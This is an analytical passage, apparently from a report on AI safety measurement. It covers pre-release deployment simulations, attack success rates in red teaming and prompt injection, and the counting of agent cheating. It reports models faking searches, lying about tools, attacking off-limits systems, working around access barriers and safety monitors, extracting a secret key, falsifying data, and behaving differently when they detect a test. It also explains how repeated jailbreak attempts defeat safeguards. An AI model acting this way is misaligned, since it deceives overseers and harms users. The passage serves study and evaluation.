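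Gringras (2026) found that the choice of benchmark explained 19.3% of the variance in safety scores, while the choice of model explained only 8.1%. Some of the benchmark's effect is harmless, since a benchmark that is harder for every model lowers all the scores without changing their order. But a reader who sees a safety score without the benchmark's name is missing information that explains more of the variance than the model's name does.

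### Simulating a release with real conversations

Deployment simulation tests an unreleased model on old conversations. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT to explain a tax form and then asked about the deadline. The researchers keep the conversation through the second question, delete the older model's reply and everything after it, and have the unreleased model write a new reply. They do this for a random sample of recent user messages, after software has removed account details and other identifying information.

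An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet. The researchers add anything of interest to their list of categories, write grading instructions for each category and freeze them. An AI grader applies the instructions, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

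Williams and colleagues write r(X→Y) for the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that users had with model Y, and r(X) for its rate after release. The forecast for GPT-5.4 came from conversations with GPT-5.2, so it is r(5.4→5.2), and the researchers later compared it with r(5.4). They measure the distance between two rates by an error factor:

error factor = max(r₁ ÷ r₂, r₂ ÷ r₁)

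A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error factor of 2 whether the true rate is 5 or 20. The factor would be infinite if either rate were zero, so the researchers add half a failure to every count and one case to every total.

Each reply is counted separately, so a long conversation influences the result more than a short one because it has more replies to sample. The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and an older model wrote the earlier ones, so the method can't capture the new model's gradual influence over a long exchange. However, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns.

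Using the same graders before and after release makes it fair to compare the forecast with the production rate, but false alarms inflate both. For a rare misbehaviour, the two could therefore agree closely while both were far too high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 misbehaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as lying about using a tool. After the model's release they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts, but no one on the team had yet looked at the production results. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

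A developer's first question is usually whether a given problem will become more or less common. For nine kinds of harmful content, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation's answer with the answer from challenging prompts, over three releases. They emphasise the cases in which the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Their results for individual categories also give the score on the smaller changes:

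| Size of the actual change | Simulation had the right direction | Challenging prompts had the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Large changes matter more, so it is reasonable to look at them separately. But nobody knows before a release which changes will be large, and the figure for a forecaster who must predict all changes is 74%. Three of the six large changes that the challenging prompts missed concern extremism, where every model scored 0% on those prompts, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation gets 9 of 10 right and the challenging prompts get 7 of 10. The simulation still looks better, but the sample is very small.

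The forecast rates were mostly close to the actual rates. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5. Across 60 category-release pairs, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A forecaster who just repeated the previous model's rates would also get such a high correlation, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error factor of about 1.5 for both.

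The researchers' formal test gave a similar result. They had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would predict failure rates better than the previous model's rates did, and they scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. Simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Simulation had the smaller error factor in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where they had changed less.

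That average depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours, because the scoring rule gives them the most weight. The simulation lost the most on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 322, much closer to GPT-5.2's 268. It gained the most on lying about tools, where it forecast 198, the actual rate was 207 and GPT-5.2's rate was 65. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation.

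A second registered hypothesis, that simulation would beat rates estimated from challenging prompts, had more support. Simulation scored better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they advise against treating this result as confirmation.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.2 had done this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the graders found that it had risen to 35.2, or 21 times the forecast.

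To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own production conversations. The ratio of the forecast to the actual rate then splits into two parts:

r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The first part measures the effect of using conversations from an older model's users. The second measures the effect of differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including the tools available to the model. The second part accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error factor would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues mainly blame a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. At least for these models, conversations with an older model were a reasonable stand-in for those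 with its successor.

Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that the audit works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new form of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT during this period. Their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of 700,000 production conversations found nothing new, so they conclude that no new type of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies.

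The rule of three would give a bound of only 0.0004% for 700,000 clean cases. The researchers' threshold of 0.003% is higher because they assume that the audit reliably detects a new behaviour only if it appears at least ten times. One success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence even for that assumption. At the 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week reported in October 2025, a rate of 0.003% would allow about half a million cases a week.

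### Whose conversations are missing

The study covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, Codex (the company's coding agent), and the API, through which other businesses build products on the models. It includes only "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, describes the lowest reasoning settings as covering the vast majority of usage.

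Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent this filtered slice of traffic. The check after release applies the same filter, so it doesn't measure misbehaviour in the conversations the filter removed. If those conversations made up 40% of traffic and misbehaviour were three times as common in them as in the rest, the overall rate would be 1.8 times the measured one (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3). That error would be larger than the median forecast error. The overall rate could also be lower than the measured one, since employees using ChatGPT at work probably ask for less sexual content than consumers do. But people may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, which would raise the rate.

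The successful forecasts therefore support claims only about text conversations between Thinking models and consumers who share their data. A hospital that sends patients' files to the model through the API is outside that population in at least two ways.

Outside researchers can't see any of this traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had each of three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

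That is a respectable result for conversations two or three years old with much weaker models, and outsiders could use the same prompts to compare companies. However, the graders for deception normally read the model's private reasoning, which outside auditors would not have because companies do not publish it. Without it, the average error factor for misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. It is also unknown whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of other companies' models as well as it does OpenAI's.

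### Models that recognise a test

Choosing different prompts changes which cases an evaluator counts. It can also change the model's behaviour in each case, if the model detects that the prompts are a test and responds differently from how it would respond to a user.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily different prompts can be recognised as tests. They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of the records from six groups of conventional tests. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people informally testing ChatGPT or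 asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test. They found these in 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of runs on a suite of tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a model's own goals. The second figure depends on the mix of tests. About 6,000 of the suite's 10,000 runs came from a single test, in which a model could sabotage safety research, and the rate in that test was 43.7%. The rate was zero in eight of the other 14 tests. Giving all 15 tests equal weight would reduce the average to about 4.5%.

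The broader category of reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", was more common. It appeared in 62% of runs on the scheming suite and 76% of runs on tests for cheating, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Another model rated how much this reasoning influenced decisions on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50 on the scheming suite, 73 on the cheating tests and less than 0.1 in real conversations. These ratings are an AI grader's interpretation of the reasoning and can't establish cause and effect. A stronger experiment would change what the model believed about being tested while keeping the task the same.

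If awareness of being tested does change a model's behaviour, the evaluator cannot correct the test score by reweighting. The mixture formula that converts a test score into a production rate assumes that the failure rate within each subgroup stays the same and only the subgroups' shares change. That assumption fails if the model behaves better on prompts that look like tests.

Tests seem to be recognisable more because they are artificial than because they are hard, so the comparison is not evidence against all hard tests. The conventional tests in this experiment were mostly artificial tasks, while challenging prompts come from real conversations. OpenAI notes that many of its own tests use production traffic and so avoid the problem.

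### Where hard tests and simulations disagree

Later system cards report both kinds of evidence, which sometimes point to different problems. On challenging prompts, GPT-5.6 performed about as well as its predecessors except on gore. A simulation with recent ChatGPT conversations forecast two statistically significant changes between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. Prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each category at a lenient 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

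The same card shows how easily the method's last step, the check after release, can fail. After publishing forecasts for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with the model's production rates.

Results from hard tests and ordinary use differed more sharply in the August update. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, in which another model played a difficult user, unsafe replies rose from 3.3% with the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the new model on real users, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The hard test may have exaggerated the problem, or the conversations that provoke unsafe replies may be too rare for a trial on ordinary traffic to detect.

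For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, hard tests and simulation agreed that the new model behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol but differed greatly on how much better:

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks an off-limits system when its assigned hacking task is extremely hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Retries or evades after a safety monitor blocks an action | 5% | 0% |
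| Causes harm in office tasks designed to mislead it, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row comes from a simulation that replayed 54,218 tasks OpenAI employees had given to Codex. An AI monitor flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Despite its two zeros in the table, Astra still occasionally overstepped its authority in the replayed tasks, for instance by extracting a secret key from a running service to read Slack messages. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than the older Sol for searching for credentials.

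The misbehaviour rate depends on how severe a problem must be to count. The monitor flagged milder problems, such as overstating confidence, in 13.6% of Astra's attempts, or about one in seven. Counting only more serious problems gives the 0.063% rate, or about one in 1,600. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks are not a direct guide to outside customers' use.

The replayed tasks were less convincing to Astra than the ChatGPT simulations were to GPT-5.2. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Coding agents depend on files, websites and other tools, and another AI model had to invent many of the responses. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either Astra or Sol voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is somewhat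 reassuring, but it can't account for suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

Small changes to a hard test can affect results as much as choosing between a test and a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The institute could not tell how much any suspicion of being in a simulation affected the model's behavior.

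Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found little misbehaviour by Astra in one scenario. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol earlier. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in up to half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

This problem may be growing. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects tests to become more misleading over time and argues that similar scores therefore mean developers are losing ground. The scores are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it.

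### Failures too rare for a random sample

Simulation can't replace hard prompts, because it can only find failures that occur in the conversations it replays. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million has a 90% chance of missing it, and even a sample of 10 million has a 37% chance. Yet if the same rate applied to 18 billion messages a week, users would encounter the failure about 1,800 times. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its method at failures that occur about once in 200,000 messages, which is 50 times the rate in this example.

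For the worst harms, the failure rate in ordinary traffic may also be the wrong measure. A terrorist seeking help with a weapon will try the requests most likely to work, so evaluators who want to know whether the model would help have to try them too. Old conversations are also a poor guide to new abilities. Users didn't ask the earlier model for things only the new one can do, so a replay may contain no request that would expose the danger. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend simulation alongside hard tests.

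They also suggest combining the two with stratified sampling, but have not yet tried it. In this method, an evaluator divides traffic into groups, called strata, and takes more cases from the riskier ones. The evaluator then uses the mixture formula, with each group's known share of traffic, to convert the results into an overall rate.

Suppose a classifier marks 0.1% of conversations as risky, one in 10,000 of those ends in a catastrophic failure, and unmarked conversations never do. The overall failure rate is then one in 10 million. A random sample of 1 million conversations would contain about 1,000 risky ones and probably no failures. If the evaluator instead took half of the sample from the risky group, the sample would contain about 50 failures. Multiplying the risky group's failure rate by its 0.1% share would give an estimate of about one in 10 million, with a standard error of about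 14% of that estimate.

OpenAI's challenging prompts can't be used for this calculation, because OpenAI selected them for past failures and has not published what share of traffic each kind represents. Williams and colleagues tried to predict production rates from scores on these prompts by fitting a line for each category to earlier models' results, but they had only three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts, and the line predicted a production rate of 0.7 per 100,000, when the actual rate was 11.4.

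Stratified sampling also depends on knowing which conversations are likely to contain failures. In the example, the other half of the sample consists of 500,000 conversations from the 99.9% that the classifier considered safe. If none of them contains a failure, by the rule of three the failure rate in that group could still be as high as six in a million, which is 60 times the rate the evaluator estimated for the whole population. The evaluator could therefore measure the expected kind of failure quite precisely and still miss a much more common kind.

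## How attack success rates depend on the number of attempts

Developers use red teaming to test how a model responds to someone determined to make it misbehave, because replaying ordinary conversations reveals little about this. In red teaming, people or automated programs act as attackers and try to get a system to do something it should refuse. Developers usually summarise the results as an attack success rate.

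The same results can give very different attack success rates, depending on whether the rate counts every attempt or only whether each model ever showed each harmful behaviour. Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests the security of AI systems, held a month-long public challenge with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to behave harmfully and succeeded 62,000 times (3.4%). The challenge covered 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours, or 968 pairs of model and behaviour. On average, each pair received about 1,900 attempts, of which 64 succeeded. Participants could therefore have succeeded at least once with every pair, which would be a success rate of 100% when counted by pair, even though most attempts failed.

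### What the rate is a share of

Despite its name, the attack success rate in most published work is the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out. A goal is something an attacker wants from the system, such as help with setting up a phishing website. Researchers typically draw up a list of goals, make one or more attempts at each, and count a goal as achieved if any attempt works. The number of attempts per goal varies from study to study, and many papers don't explain clearly how they computed the rate.

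Chouldechova and colleagues treat a published attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which four choices define. Success criteria determine which responses count as harmful. A goal distribution describes the population that the listed goals are meant to represent. Attack conditions specify what the attacker knows and can do, including whether the attacker can practise on the system under test. An aggregation rule combines the results of separate attempts into one verdict per goal.

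Two aggregation rules are especially common:

single-attempt rate = probability that one response to a randomly drawn goal is harmful

best-of-*K* rate = probability that at least one of *K* responses to a randomly drawn goal is harmful

Another option is to try each attack on every goal and report the rate for the most successful attack. Researchers have used the term "Top-1" both for this rate and for the best-of-*K* rate, so a paper that uses the term may leave readers unsure which of the two it reports.

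Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison of attack success rates. The two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each published rate must be a sound estimate of its probability (measurement validity). They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard one. The new drug could look better only because researchers followed its patients for less time. Enrolling more patients would narrow the confidence intervals but would not make the comparison fairer.

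### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. As in the rule of three, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

This gives the result for a single goal. The rate for a whole test is the average over its goals, and it depends on how *p* varies between them. The systems below all fail in 1% of single attempts:

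| Attempts per goal | Every goal has *p* = 1% | A tenth of goals have *p* = 10%, the rest 0% | 1% of goals always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

A persistent attacker could eventually achieve any goal against the system in the second column. Repeated attempts do not help an attacker against the system in the last column, and its developer might be able to remove the danger by fixing a few specific weaknesses. A test with one attempt per goal cannot distinguish these systems.

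Measured rates can fall between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system will read, such as a web page. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

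If every goal had a 4.7% chance per attempt, the formula would give 38% after ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% after 100, which is far too high. A mixture of possible and impossible goals fits much better. If attempts had about a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the other 37%, the success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. The measured rates show that the goals differed greatly in difficulty, or that repeated attempts at the same goal tended to fail together. They don't prove that about a third of the goals were impossible, because other mixtures would fit three numbers about as well.

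If single attempts succeed at an average rate of *p* and attempts at each goal are independent, the best-of-*K* rate lies between *p* and 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. It equals the lower limit when some goals always succeed and the others never do, and the upper limit when all goals are equally vulnerable. These limits are far apart for large *K*, so the single-attempt rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

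This matters for reading some of the most recent safety scores. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company updated in December 2026, includes benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse. They measure how well a model's safeguards resist attempts to get help with such weapons, and 54 models have a score on each. Gray Swan defines the score as the chance of a break, or successful attack, within one attempt. The last column below applies the two limits to the chemical scores:

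| Model | Chemical misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, one attempt | Chemical misuse, possible range after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.4% to 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2.3% to 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 5.7% to 99.7% |

These scores are much easier to compare than most because the number of attempts is stated and is the same for every model, but their scope is narrow. Someone seeking help with a chemical weapon is unlikely to give up after one refusal, and the ranges overlap so much that the models could rank differently after 100 attempts. Account bans and other monitoring might stop an attacker well before 100 attempts, which is a reason to report rates at several values of *K*.

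The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models with single messages and in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Cisco, their employer, reports success rates of 2% to 65% for single messages and 8% to 88% for conversations. The models also ranked differently in the two tests. Cisco sells security products for AI systems and so has an interest in such findings, but attackers very likely do better when they can adapt.

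In longer conversations, the number of attempts also depends on what counts as an attempt. In its Arena, a series of public red-teaming competitions, Gray Swan counts every message from a participant. A conversation in which the participant sends ten messages therefore counts as ten attempts, but it would count as one in a test that gives one verdict per conversation.

Measuring success per participant gives yet another rate. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 Arena participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks. That means 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but 26% of participants (1,179) had at least one break. If every participant had sent the average of about 1,260 messages, with a 2.8% chance of success each time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Most participants probably sent far fewer messages than the average, had a much lower chance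 of success, or both.

### The best of 392 responses against a single response

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their new attack method achieved 89% of its goals against Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, while an established method achieved 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

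For the new method, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses under each of 49 model settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a grader decided whether it was harmful. For the established method, they graded a single response per goal. The new method's success rate is therefore roughly a best-of-392 rate, because the scoring model closely resembled the grader, while the established method's is a single-attempt rate. If each response to a goal has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful response in 392 attempts is 98%.

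The new method may still be better, but the two figures aren't enough to show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give the established method 392 tries. This was feasible because that method produces 500 successive versions of each attack.

A rerun of Huang and colleagues' 100 requests on two sizes of Llama 2, with 49 responses per request under every setting, tested how much the settings themselves mattered. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under all but the most extreme settings, while the best-of-49 rate varied much more. Under some settings, the chance of success fell for many requests and rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-attempt average, but they made more requests likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries. Much of the advantage that Huang and colleagues attributed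 to the settings therefore came from combining them with repetition.

Repeating a request without any attack can succeed almost as often as using the best attack method. In a large study, Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models, with about 50 attempts per goal for each method. Their baseline was the original requests without any attack, but they tried each one only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each original request 50 times on Llama 2 7B, 83% of the requests succeeded. The best method in Chu and colleagues' study scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored less than 60%.

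The two studies used different graders, so 83% and 88% can't be compared exactly. Even so, a 60% success rate after 50 attempts is not evidence that a method does better than asking the same question 50 times. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results provide little evidence about the safeguards of current models, but the same arithmetic applies to any system whose responses vary between attempts.

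### Goals that were not harmful

A comparison with equal numbers of attempts is still unsound if it uses the wrong goals. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of content that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Without any attack, the models complied with 31% to 52% of these requests, and in some categories the rate was above 80%. These rates could mean that the models were very unsafe or that many of the requests were acceptable. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading.

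Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying with one request would clearly violate the policy, complying with seven might, and complying with two would not. If a model complied with eight of the ten, at least seven of its "successes" were therefore on borderline or permitted requests.

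Many of the borderline requests began with "Can you", so a model could say it was able to help without doing anything the policy forbids. In the example responses that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the only request that clearly violated the policy. If only clear violations counted, the attack success rate against Llama 3 in this category would have been zero, although one request is far too few to support any conclusion.

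Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness, because a higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech may mean only that the researchers wrote milder requests about adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons when each set of requests reflects what users ask, since the rates then measure how often the system complies with each kind of harmful request in practice. Rates from lists that researchers make up don't measure this.

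### Graders that err differently on different systems

Grader errors also affect measured attack success rates, and can make one system look safer than another when both are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader judges about 80% of responses correctly for each system, yet the expected measured rate is 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

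The grader-error formula shows how this can happen. For the first system, the reported numbers imply that the grader catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, which gives a measured success rate of (0.5 × 76%) + (0.5 × 16%) = 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. Its accuracy is the same on both systems because it misses fewer successful attacks on the second but wrongly flags more failed ones. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each system and attack method.

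In one published test, the choice of grader changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and graded the responses in two ways. A grader that followed fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a grader based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Unless the graders used different definitions of success, at least one must have made very different errors on the two models.

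Repeated attempts can greatly increase the effect of a grader's false positives on the reported success rate. Suppose a system refuses every harmful request, but the grader wrongly counts 1% of its refusals as successful attacks. With one attempt per goal, the reported success rate would be 1%. With 100 attempts, it would be 63% if the errors were independent. In practice, a grader may make the same mistake about similar responses, which would reduce the effect. Still, a best-of-392 rate is hard to trust unless someone has manually checked the responses that the grader counted as successes.

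### Prompt-injection rates by attempt and by scenario

Developers differ in how much they disclose about repeated attempts. VentureBeat noted in early 2026 that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 included prompt-injection scores but did not show how they changed over repeated attempts. For each test, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

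For coding tasks, Anthropic used an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic also reports results for a stronger version of the attacker on the same scenarios. The table shows the rates for models that reason before acting, without an additional safeguard that inspects incoming material for hidden instructions:

| Model | Older attacker, attempts | Older attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
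|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

With the older attacker, Fable 5.1 looks three and a half times as vulnerable as Opus 5 when measured by the share of attempts that succeed, but only slightly more vulnerable when measured by the share of scenarios with at least one success. The successes were also concentrated in a few scenarios. If Sonnet 5 had been equally vulnerable in every scenario, its success rate of 0.3% per attempt would have produced at least one success in about 18 of the 40 scenarios, but only seven had any.

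With the stronger attacker, the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack is much less useful for comparing models, because every model is at or near the maximum of 40. Opus 5 reached 40 with 91% of attempts succeeding, and Sonnet 5, when acting without reasoning first, reached it with 40%. The count can also hide the effect of a safeguard. Inspecting incoming material reduced the success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18% of attempts, but attackers still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. That safeguard would seriously hinder an attacker with a single try, but an attacker with 200 tries would probably get through.

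Changing the attacker also reversed the ranking of two models. Opus 5 was much more robust than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and much less robust against the stronger one, although the scenarios, number of attempts and counting rule were the same. Chouldechova and colleagues would class this as a difference in attack conditions. The reversal shows why an attack success rate should be reported with a description of the attacker as well as the value of *K*.

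Another model produced many of the responses counted in Fable 5.1's figures. When a classifier detects possible hacking, Anthropic's system hands the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, including all the successful attacks. The overall success rate of 57% therefore combines a rate of roughly 89% on the requests that Opus 4.8 answered with 0% on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Customers use the combined system, so the 57% rate applies to the product they use. Fable 5.1's own rate covers only requests that the classifier had let through, which may have contained the weaker attacks.

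In a separate test of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, Fable 5.1 did better when successful attacks were counted by attempt, and Opus 5 did better when they were counted by scenario. Out of 2,800 attempts in 14 scenarios, two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and five succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Anthropic reasonably treats the difference in attempts as noise, and the difference of one scenario is no stronger evidence.

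Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who could practise on the scenarios used for scoring and had many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they are facing, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. However, an attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page may get thousands of attempts with no further work, since every agent that reads the page is a new target. The success rate per attempt would then help to estimate the number of victims, while the rate per scenario better suits an attacker who keeps trying the same target.

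The number of attempts can differ between tests even within one system card. Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser had 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, and attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten of the scenarios, or 9%. In the coding test with the older attacker, attacks succeeded in 78% of scenarios. This gap is weak evidence that browsing is much safer than coding, because each coding scenario had 20 times as many attempts. The rates per attempt are much closer, at 2.6% for browsing and 9.3% for coding, although differences between the attackers and the tasks still affect them.

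### When a single success is enough

Many red teamers would object that they aren't trying to measure a rate. They want to prove that a failure is possible, and one verified example does that whether it took one attempt or a million. The example can also show engineers what to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, and criticize success rates that people use to compare systems or attack methods.

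For some decisions, one example may be enough. If a tester finds a reliable way to get instructions for a biological weapon, the developer has good reason to act before anyone works out what share of other requests would also have succeeded. But when red teamers find nothing, the value of their result depends on how many attempts they made and how good those attempts were. No successes in ten attempts is compatible with a success rate as high as 26% per attempt, by the same 95% confidence calculation that gives the rule of three.

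Testers can also report how much the first success cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, does this for safeguards against high-risk misuse. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each "broke for under $300", and a break cost $24 in Grok's weakest area. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up against the attacks FAR.AI tried.

A price reflects both the number of attempts and the cost of each, so it is closer than a success rate to what an attacker cares about. If every attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, the first success costs $100 on average. If instead 1% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, an attacker who knows which goals are vulnerable pays $1, and an attacker who wants anything else never succeeds at any price. The price of the cheapest break, such as Grok's $24, therefore describes a system's weakest point and is only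 weak evidence about the rest of its defences. If nobody managed to break a model, the amount the testers spent is only a lower limit on the price, and a more skilled team might have succeeded for less.

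## How cheating by AI agents is counted

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. It can misbehave even when nobody is attacking it. Cheating, also called reward hacking, means gaining credit in a way the task forbids, such as by copying a hidden answer instead of working it out. Evaluators who find cheating have to decide how to count it and what to do with the affected runs when they calculate how capable the agent is.

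### One set of runs, three time horizons

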